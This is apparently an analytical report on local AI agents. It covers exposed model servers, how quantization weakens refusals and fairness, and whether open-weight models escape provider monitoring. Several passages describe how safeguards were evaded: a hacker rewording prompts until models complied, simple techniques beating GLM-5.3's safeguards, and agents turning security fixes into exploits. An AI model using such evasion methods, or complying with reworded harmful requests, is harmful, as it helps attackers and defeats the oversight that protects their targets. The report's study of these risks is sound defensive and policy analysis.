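SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that scans the internet, looked for self-hosted models by searching for publicly reachable Ollama servers. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports 175,000 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Of these, 23,000, or 13%, accounted for most of the observed activity.

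SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that 48% of the servers had tool calling enabled. It quotes the researchers' warning that a server with tools can carry out privileged operations, while one without them can only produce harmful text. The danger is greatest where the server doesn't require a password.

The number of local agents could be far above or far below the survey's figure of 175,000. An internet scan misses runtimes that accept connections only from their own machine, as a private user's normally does. The scan also counted servers that support tool calls, many of which may never have run an agent.

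A stranger who connects to an open server isn't using a local agent either, since someone else is running the model. The owner could log the stranger's prompts, but an owner who left the server open by accident probably isn't checking. The stranger can use the model without an account, and any complaint about misuse may lead to the owner's address rather than the stranger's.

### Why a lack of reports proves little

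Companies that host models publish cases of misuse from their own services, so published cases will mostly involve hosted models, no matter how often people misuse local ones. The victim of an attack usually sees its effects but cannot tell which model, if any, the attacker used.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If n serious incidents occur in a year, and each has a probability d of leading to a public report that identifies the type of model, then

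P(no reports) = (1 − d)ⁿ

Suppose there are 50 incidents, and the chance of hearing about each one, d, is 20% for hosted models and 1% for local models. Both values are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. The chance of hearing about none of the incidents is then about 1 in 70,000 for hosted models and 61% for local models.

With the lower value, a year without reports should leave people close to what they believed before. Someone who began by thinking that no incidents and 50 incidents were equally likely would still give 50 incidents a probability of 38%. The lack of reports is also no sign that misuse is common. Better evidence would have to come from victims, seized computers or security companies that examine malicious software, as ESET did.

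### Privacy

OpenAI could read the propagandists' internal reports because it receives everything its users type. That includes a lawyer's draft, a patient's questions about a diagnosis and a journalist's notes on a source. Even if a company promises not to look, stored conversations can leak, and a court can order the company to hand them over. Anthropic's two-stage search suggests that the volume of conversations no longer keeps them private, because a model can review millions of transcripts, far too many for staff to read.

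A local model never sends the user's text to an AI company, so the company can't see it. This protects a fraudster as much as a doctor. A developer can't build a version that is private only for lawful users, because someone would have to look at what users do to tell which ones are lawful.

The protection does not cover data that the agent's tools send outside the machine. If the agent searches the web for a drug's side effects, the search engine receives the query.

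An organisation can have both privacy and oversight. A hospital can run a model on its own machines, log every call and have its own security staff review the logs. Patient records then stay in the building, and someone other than the agent's user still checks its work. For a person running an agent at home, nobody else reviews the logs unless they ask someone to.

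## Whether compression changes a model's safety behaviour

When a model runs on a user's own machine, the developer's only remaining safeguard is the behaviour trained into the weights. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, avoid stereotypes and sometimes use tools carefully. They usually test the 16-bit version, but most local users run a 4-bit file that someone else made. Users can remove these safeguards on purpose by retraining the weights, so the effect of quantization matters mainly for people who never meant to change the model's behaviour.

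Some small models from 2023 and 2024 lost many of their refusals when quantized to four bits, though the quality of their other replies declined little. Two much larger models from 2026 kept nearly all of their refusals, even below three bits.

### Refusals after quantizing the weights

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and file format across six models with at most about 7 billion parameters. Each combination received harmful requests and separate tasks that measured text quality. In ten combinations, the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points although text quality stayed about the same or improved.

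| Format | Files tested | Files that kept quality but lost refusals | Largest change in refusals (judge model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 2 | 16.4 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The last column is based on a language model's judgments of the replies, and its worst losses are somewhat smaller than those on the study's main measure. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 of the items and agreed with the first judge on 90% of them. All ten files stayed on the list with the new labels.

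In the AWQ and GPTQ results, refusals fell by 68 points for the GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, while its text quality rose by 8 points. Quantization rarely improves text quality that much, so something else, such as the chat template, may have differed between the builds.

Refusal rates look much steadier in newer and larger models. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B on openly harmful requests. The model refused 97.9% of them at 16 bits per weight, 97.8% at 5.2 and 98.4% at 2.8. Gemma-4-31B refused about 96% in both its 4-bit and 2-bit files. Refusal rates this high probably mean the requests were easy to judge, so less obvious requests could still reveal a loss.

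### Why two 4-bit files can behave differently

In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on less obvious requests. One test used 400 jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm.

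A second test used a different set of requests and made refusing harder. On this test, Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful replies to 18.0% of requests at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits, according to a judge model. Kaya read a sample of the replies and found a larger increase of 19 percentage points, with a margin of error from 6 to 33. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change on either test.

To find out whether any disturbance of the weights would have had these effects, Kaya built altered 16-bit models. If W is the original matrix and Q(W) its quantized version, the rounding error is

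E = Q(W) − W

In the earlier example, 4-bit rounding turned a weight of 0.12 into 0.10, so the error, E, was −0.02. Reversing the error gives 0.14, a change of the same size in the opposite direction. Kaya did this to whole models and made six versions with shuffled or random errors of matching size. The table shows the difference in compliance rate between each altered model and the original, in percentage points.

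| Change to the weights | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks | Qwen2.5-3B, harder test |
|---|---|---|
| The real rounding error | −10.7 | +4.8 |
| The same error reversed | +3.7 | −3.0 |
| Six shuffled or random errors, average | −1.1 | +0.4 |

The reversed errors moved both models the opposite way, though neither shift is significant on its own. Half the real error made Llama comply 5.8 percentage points less often but hardly changed its predictions of ordinary text, so a perplexity test would probably have missed the change in compliance.

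A given quantized file applies the same rounding error to every prompt. If that error slightly favours compliance, its effects on many close decisions add up instead of cancelling out. The margin account of failed tool calls doesn't cover this, because it treats rounding as random noise that pushes decisions either way.

Differences in rounding error may also explain why studies disagree about the same model. Kadadekar found that Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate fell 23 points with AWQ and 21 with GPTQ. In Kaya's jailbreak test, an AWQ version of that model behaved like the original, and a GPTQ version complied 5 points less often. The prompts differed too, but each build has its own rounding error, so a result for one AWQ file may not hold for another.

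Averages over several models can hide shifts in individual ones. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a group of small models refused, on average, 18.6% of harmless prompts at 16 bits and 19.1% at four. Yet the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Kaya found no significant shift at eight bits after correcting for multiple comparisons. At four bits, smaller blocks and a mix of 4-bit and 6-bit weights did not remove Qwen's shift. Neither of the two models that shifted in the default 4-bit format shifted in Q4_K_M, which agrees with the small changes in Kadadekar's table. This is encouraging for local users because Q4_K_M is so common, but Kaya made the files without an importance matrix, which many uploaders use.

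### Refusals and the KV cache

Users who compress the KV cache to save memory take a separate risk. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* left the weights of eleven models at 16 bits and compressed only the cache. Its main measure is

refusals lost = requests refused before compression but answered after it / requests refused before compression

With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals, Mistral-7B 15.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 0.8%. Qwen's loss would be hard to overlook, because even with a 6-bit cache its score on an instruction-following test fell from 69.5% to 16.8%. Mistral's smaller loss is easier to miss, because its perplexity rose by only 3%.

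The paper attributes the difference to where each model encodes refusals. As in a block of weights, outliers in a few positions of the stored keys and values set the scale and leave the smaller numbers with little precision. Refusing depends on a small part of the stored information, and if that part consists of small numbers, rounding can destroy it while leaving most other abilities intact.

To locate the damage, the researchers compressed one layer at a time to three bits. In Qwen, compressing the first layer alone caused a loss of 68.8%. Mistral's most sensitive layer caused a loss of 34.2%, and 12 of its 32 layers each caused more than 10%. The researchers then gave every position in each model's most sensitive layer its own scale, so that large numbers no longer reduced the precision of small ones. This removed 77% of that layer's loss in Mistral but only 55% in Qwen, where refusals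 seem to depend partly on the large numbers themselves.

The two main repairs follow from this. One keeps the first two layers of the cache in 16 bits, which took 7% more cache memory in Qwen. The other uses each scale for only 64 numbers, which took about 3% more. The table shows the refusals lost with each repair.

| Model | Cache | No repair | First two layers in 16 bits | A scale for every 64 numbers |
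|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4-bit | 90.3% | 1.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4-bit | 15.2% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4-bit | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2-bit | 92.0% | 79.2% | 2.7% |

In Qwen and Gemma, the better repair for each model restores almost all of the lost refusals, while the other has little effect. In Mistral, even the better repair restores only about half. Choosing between the two repairs took about 35 minutes of computing per model.

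These results don't transfer directly to llama.cpp. Its q4_0 format already has a scale for every 32 numbers, which should help models like Gemma-2 but probably not those like Qwen-2.5-7B. An 8-bit cache can also reduce refusals, depending on the format. Qwen lost 0.2% of its refusals with simple 8-bit rounding, but 7.1% and 30.3% with two 8-bit floating-point formats in vLLM.

Larger models tolerated more cache compression. Mistral-Small-24B was safe with a 4-bit cache, and Qwen-2.5-72B collapsed only at two bits. The paper includes no model from 2026. Qwen3.8-27B stores a KV cache for only a quarter of its layers, so nobody can infer its behaviour from Qwen-2.5-7B's.

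### Stereotypes

In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested fairness with 12,148 multiple-choice questions whose text doesn't give the answer, so the right choice is always that nobody can tell. A typical question might describe an older and a younger applicant and ask which of them is bad with computers. Three models answered every question five times at each of five precisions. The table gives the share of questions that drew no stereotyped answer at 16 bits but at least one after quantization.

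| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% |

This measure can only go up, because it starts from questions with no stereotyped answers. On questions where the models had already leaned towards the stereotype, the share of stereotyped answers fell from 96% to 71% at three bits. The overall average still rose, from 17.5% at 16 bits to 24.2% at three, and the models chose "unknown" less often. These models therefore do become more biased at three bits, but the 4-bit column alone doesn't establish a net increase.

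On the same kind of question, Ferrara found no decline in Qwen3.6-27B, which answered 97.2% correctly at 16 bits and 97.4% at 2.8 bits. But when the questions were open-ended, Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, found stereotypes in 23.8% of the model's answers at 5.2 bits and 26.7% at 2.8 bits. On a second open-ended benchmark, the rate rose from 13.5% to 23.0% between the same two versions.

Ferrara concludes that quantization makes the models people use more biased, but gives no 16-bit result for either open-ended test, so the original model may have produced as many stereotypes as the 4-bit version. The second benchmark does suggest that going from four bits to under three increases bias. Letting the model reason before answering roughly halved the rate of stereotypes in Qwen3.6-27B and made little difference in Gemma-4-31B. Those two comparisons rely on a small judge model that counted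 far fewer stereotypes than Claude did.

### Invented packages

Coding agents often install packages, which are software that other people have published. If an agent makes up a package name, the installation normally fails and the agent can try something else. But models tend to make up the same names repeatedly, so an attacker can publish malicious software under one of those names. The agent then installs it without an error. If the agent runs commands without approval, no one is there to notice the unfamiliar name.

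Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Secure or Suspect?*, asked five sizes of Qwen coding model for commands that install packages for the programming language Go. For tasks based on 5,435 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, these shares of the packages did not appear to exist:

| Model size | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 40.6% | 96.1% |
| 1.5B | 46.2% | 62.9% |
| 3B | 33.3% | 92.1% |
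| 7B | 34.0% | 10.2% |
| 14B | 30.5% | 37.1% |

Quantizing to eight bits changed the rate by less than 2.5 percentage points in every model except the 3B one. The 7B model's improvement at four bits is probably specific to this set of questions, because on the other two sets the share of packages it invented was 9 to 11 points higher at four bits than at eight. Among the real packages that the 4-bit 7B model named for the Stack Overflow tasks, 19.6% had known security flaws, compared with 12.9% at 16 bits.

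The absolute rates are probably too high. Haque and colleagues counted a package as invented if its web address didn't respond, but Go can sometimes install such a package. The models also had to answer from memory, while an agent can look a package up first. Still, about a third or more of the packages failed the check at 16 bits, so a user who switches to a more precise file still needs protection. A harness that installs only packages from an approved list would block invented names at any precision.

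### Careful agents

Most of these tests involve a single request to a chat model, but an agent may do harm during a task that nobody would refuse, for example by deleting a folder it should have kept. The closest evidence on 2026 models is the customer-service test by Jang and colleagues. However, the extra calls that Gemma-4-31B made at four bits were to missing tools, so they had no effect, and the repair prompt helps only with invalid calls.

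No study seems to have compared how often the same agent takes harmful or unauthorised actions at 16-bit and 4-bit precision. Kovalenko and Redchych's simulated office would suit such a study because its program already checks whether an agent asked before taking a destructive action. Running a model there at both precisions would show whether quantization makes it less likely to ask.

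## The argument that local agents weaken oversight

If no AI company can see what a local agent does, every improvement in local models also increases what people can do unobserved. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) draws a conclusion for regulators. Because models that fit on one graphics card trail the best models by a year or less, anyone will probably be able to use a new capability without restrictions within a year, which makes it harder to regulate. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

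1. Agents able to do serious harm will run on consumer hardware within a predictable time after hosted models first have the ability.
2. Provider monitoring now prevents a real share of such harm.
3. Nothing else replaces provider monitoring for local agents.
4. Therefore, each dangerous capability leaves oversight some time after it first appears.

Epoch AI's remark covers the first premise and the conclusion. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) states the third premise in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which explains that once a developer releases a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards and run copies "on private systems beyond monitoring". AISI calls this a persistent and irreversible risk.

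Saxe makes the boldest case for the second premise in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argues that hosted models were risky for attackers because the provider logged everything, so anyone who later discovered an attack could learn the attacker's methods and targets. He thinks this risk kept many attackers away from AI agents until June 2026, when the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model capable of long hacking tasks.

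The argument is strongest when it concerns a fixed level of ability. The conclusion still follows if local models eventually become good enough to do serious harm, even if hosted models stay far ahead of them. Nor does the argument require that monitoring of hosted models catch most attackers, as long as logging deters many of them.

### Whether dangerous agents will fit on consumer hardware

Hacking is the dangerous capability that has been measured most clearly. AISI gave models 70 short security tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks. In one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported Epoch AI's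 figure for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

| Measured by | Open-weight models | Lag in hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The lag is therefore predictable only to within several months.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested how well GLM-5.3 can attack real software. When an open-source project publishes a security fix, anyone can study the changed code and work out the flaw, while users remain exposed until the update reaches them. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each version, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. Similar attempts on Chrome cost about $100,000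 in total and failed.

However, GLM-5.3 is far too large for consumer hardware. Even its smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At four bits per weight, it would take 160 GB of memory. To fit on a 32 GB card, it would have to be quantized to 0.8 bits per weight.

In September, jyn wrote in *a year to fix security* that just about anyone with "a bit of savings" can run Flash. Someone who buys a machine with 128 GB of shared memory could load Flash at about 2.5 bits per weight. But Ament and colleagues used the full GLM-5.3 through paid online services, so their result doesn't show that Flash could do the same, especially at 2.5 bits.

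Before a local agent can gain a dangerous ability, an open-weight model of any size has to match the closed model that has it, and then a much smaller model has to match the open-weight one. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models running on a consumer graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Two months later, it estimated that open-weight models of any size were about three months behind, which suggests that the smaller models took another three to nine months to catch up.

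If small models gain hacking ability equally fast, it will reach consumer hardware 9 to 16 months after it first appears. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its first model that could build sophisticated attacks on its own. A local equivalent would then arrive between January and August 2027. This estimate is crude because the 9- and 16-month lags come from different tests, and small models may fall further behind on tasks this long.

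Slow hardware could also protect targets when an attack has a deadline. At the price AISI gives for GLM-5.2, $1,000 buys about 2.2 billion tokens. If 1% of them were output, an RTX 3090 generating 44 tokens per second would need almost six days for the output alone, and Firefox ships updates every week.

Another obstacle is the software around the model. 4o4-ai's *claude mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering* summarises an essay by the AI writer Nathan Lambert, who argues that a downloaded model is of little use without computing power and tools. The Firefox experiment partly supports him, since the whole project cost over $100,000, including preliminary tests and a realistic test environment. But once someone has built such tools, others can copy them as easily as the weights.

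Local agents may already be capable of simpler attacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two closed models from late 2025. Uren thinks the man could now do it just as easily with Qwen3.6 on his own machine, but cites no test of this. The man's prompts were vague and unskilled, so a local model would have to supply most of the expertise, as the closed models did.

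### What monitoring has stopped

Providers have shut down propaganda accounts, and some of Anthropic's classifiers would have blocked break-ins by its own models. Nobody knows what share of harm such measures prevent, and the Addis Ababa case is discouraging. In more than 1,000 of the hacker's sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. He said he was carrying out an authorised security test, and whenever a model objected, he reworded the request until it complied. The security company OALABS Research reconstructed his attacks from files on a server he had broken into, not from an AI company's logs.

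Ament and colleagues also didn't trigger any safeguards at Z.ai or any other provider. They called their work a security exercise but otherwise acted just like real attackers. Uren says this is because legitimate security testing and criminal hacking look the same to anyone who doesn't know the user's intent.

Some companies' safeguards are much stronger than others'. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never got past Claude's. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Anthropic and OpenAI also require organisations to register before using the models most capable of such attacks, which gives the companies some of the context that a prompt lacks. The second premise is therefore more plausible for these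 models than for the ones the Addis Ababa hacker used.

Saxe's claim about deterrence is harder to check. If attackers had been avoiding AI agents because of the logs, attacks should have increased once GLM-5.2 offered them an alternative. There is little sign of this so far. Surveys that Epoch AI conducted with the polling company Ipsos in June and September 2026, reported in *Data Insights*, found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. In October, *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) relayed Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release.

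This is only weak evidence against Saxe. A survey of individuals can miss attacks on companies, criminals may need more than three months to change their methods, and victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used. But Saxe gives no figures for how many attackers the logs had deterred, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### Defences that work against any agent

An owner who wants to cause harm can switch off containers, approval prompts and other safeguards on their own device. Protection against such an owner has to come from the systems the agent attacks or the services it uses.

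The Firefox experiment shows how much the target's own defences matter. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 exploited a flaw that a published fix had revealed, but Firefox's other protections kept it from the file it was after. The attacks on the most recent versions succeeded only because the model combined the published flaw with a second, unpublished one. The team reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Mozilla's repair, released on 27 October, protects users from local agents, hosted agents and human hackers.

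AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The results may therefore overstate what agents can do against a well-guarded company. They are probably more accurate for organisations that have nobody watching their networks.

Defenders use AI too, and they can get the best closed models months before attackers get an open-weight equivalent. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Local models are useful to defenders who can't easily send logs and vulnerability reports outside their own systems, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. An essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *when guardrails go wrong*, presents an accidental attack on Hugging Face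 as a clear example of open models making defence easier.

Better software security does little against fraud, where the target is a person. Saxe expects agents to run long romance and investment scams with hardly any human supervision. The victim's bank may still stop a transfer, but it sees the scam only at the end. Such defences also can't connect many small incidents to one user, as a provider can with its logs. The third premise is too strong as a claim about preventing harm, but it is more accurate about investigating it.

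### Rented servers

An attacker who wants the most capable unmonitored agent has little reason to use a laptop. Saxe notes that GLM-5.2 runs on eight H200s, NVIDIA's data-centre cards, and companies rent out such machines. The model's developer can't see what happens on them, and the agent is far more capable than one running on a 27B model. On this view, local agents add little to the risk that open-weight models already create.

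However, renting involves a host that has a payment record and can shut down the machine or answer a court order. If the host offers the model as a service, it also receives every prompt, as an AI company does. If it rents out only the machine, the customer controls the runtime, and the host normally sees little more than how busy the machine is and where it connects.

Attackers can pay with stolen cards or find a host that doesn't vet its customers. Saxe predicts a black market in hosted open-weight models, like those for malware and stolen passwords. But even a criminal host has servers that police can seize. Uren reports that Operation Endgame, an international police operation, took down 106 servers and domains belonging to the malware network SocGholish in June 2026. Criminal services often return after such raids, and one that police disrupted in May 2024 was back by October. Still,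 rebuilding takes criminals time and effort, and the raids make them distrust one another. When attackers run their models at home, police have no shared server to seize.

How much risk local agents add depends on what their users would otherwise have done. Suppose 100 attackers switch to local agents. As invented rates, suppose AI companies would have stopped half of the attackers using their services, and server hosts one in twenty. If 40 of the attackers would have used an AI company and 60 a rented server, the switch lets 20 + 3 = 23 more of them go ahead. If all 100 would have rented a server, only 5 more go ahead. The added risk therefore comes mainly from people who would otherwise have used an AI company's service, probably because they have too little money or skill to set up a large model on a server.

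### What each policy can reach

Most policies apply to a model before its release or to a company that handles it afterwards. Only the last policy in the table still works once the model is on the attacker's own machine.

| Policy | What it can affect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before weights are released | Models from developers who cooperate or have to by law | Models already released |
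| Delayed release | Flaws that defenders can fix during the delay | Flaws that emerge later |
| Duties on hosts | Open-weight models on rented servers | Models on a user's own machine |
| Duties on download sites | New downloads from those sites | Copies that people already have or pass on |
| Hardening of targets | Break-ins by any agent or person | Harm that needs no security flaw, such as fraud |

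Government testers have so far published their results on the leading Chinese models only after release. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 had probably been the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, though well behind the strongest closed US models. CAISI later found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was better. Such reports can warn defenders, but they come too late to prevent the weights' release. Testing before release would help only if it measured what the model can do without its safeguards and if the developer or its government were willing to act on a bad result.

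Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said they knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as a public reason for a delay, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

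Z.ai also announced systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, but these protect only the company's own service. A longer delay also couldn't have prevented the Firefox attacks. They relied on fixes that Mozilla published after GLM-5.3's release, so defenders couldn't have dealt with those flaws in advance.

**Hosts and download sites.** A law could require hosts to check who their customers are and to screen for attacks. No provider intervened in the Firefox experiment, which suggests room for improvement. But this approach will reach fewer agents as smaller models improve. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) similarly argued that restricting computing power for training slows the spread of capabilities but doesn't stop it, because better algorithms need less computing power over time. Download sites have even less control. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5.3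 Flash under the MIT licence, so anyone can redistribute it.

In July 2026, Lawfare relayed a source's claim that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies lobby the US administration to ban open-weight models. It also pointed out that free models threaten those labs' business. A US ban wouldn't bind the Chinese developers behind GLM, Kimi and Qwen. Law-abiding users, including defenders, would be the most likely to comply.

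Uren considers keeping dangerous models from attackers an unwinnable battle. He wants governments to improve the security of government and private systems to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Claude Mythos 5 on their desk. Saxe also puts defence first, and would give defenders the best closed models even if some attackers gained access to them too.

Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship, and ship them faster. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. That delay is no longer enough if a model can work out the flaw from the repaired code. Ament and colleagues expect the problem to spread to closed software as models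 get better at turning finished programs back into readable code. They do not say whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall.
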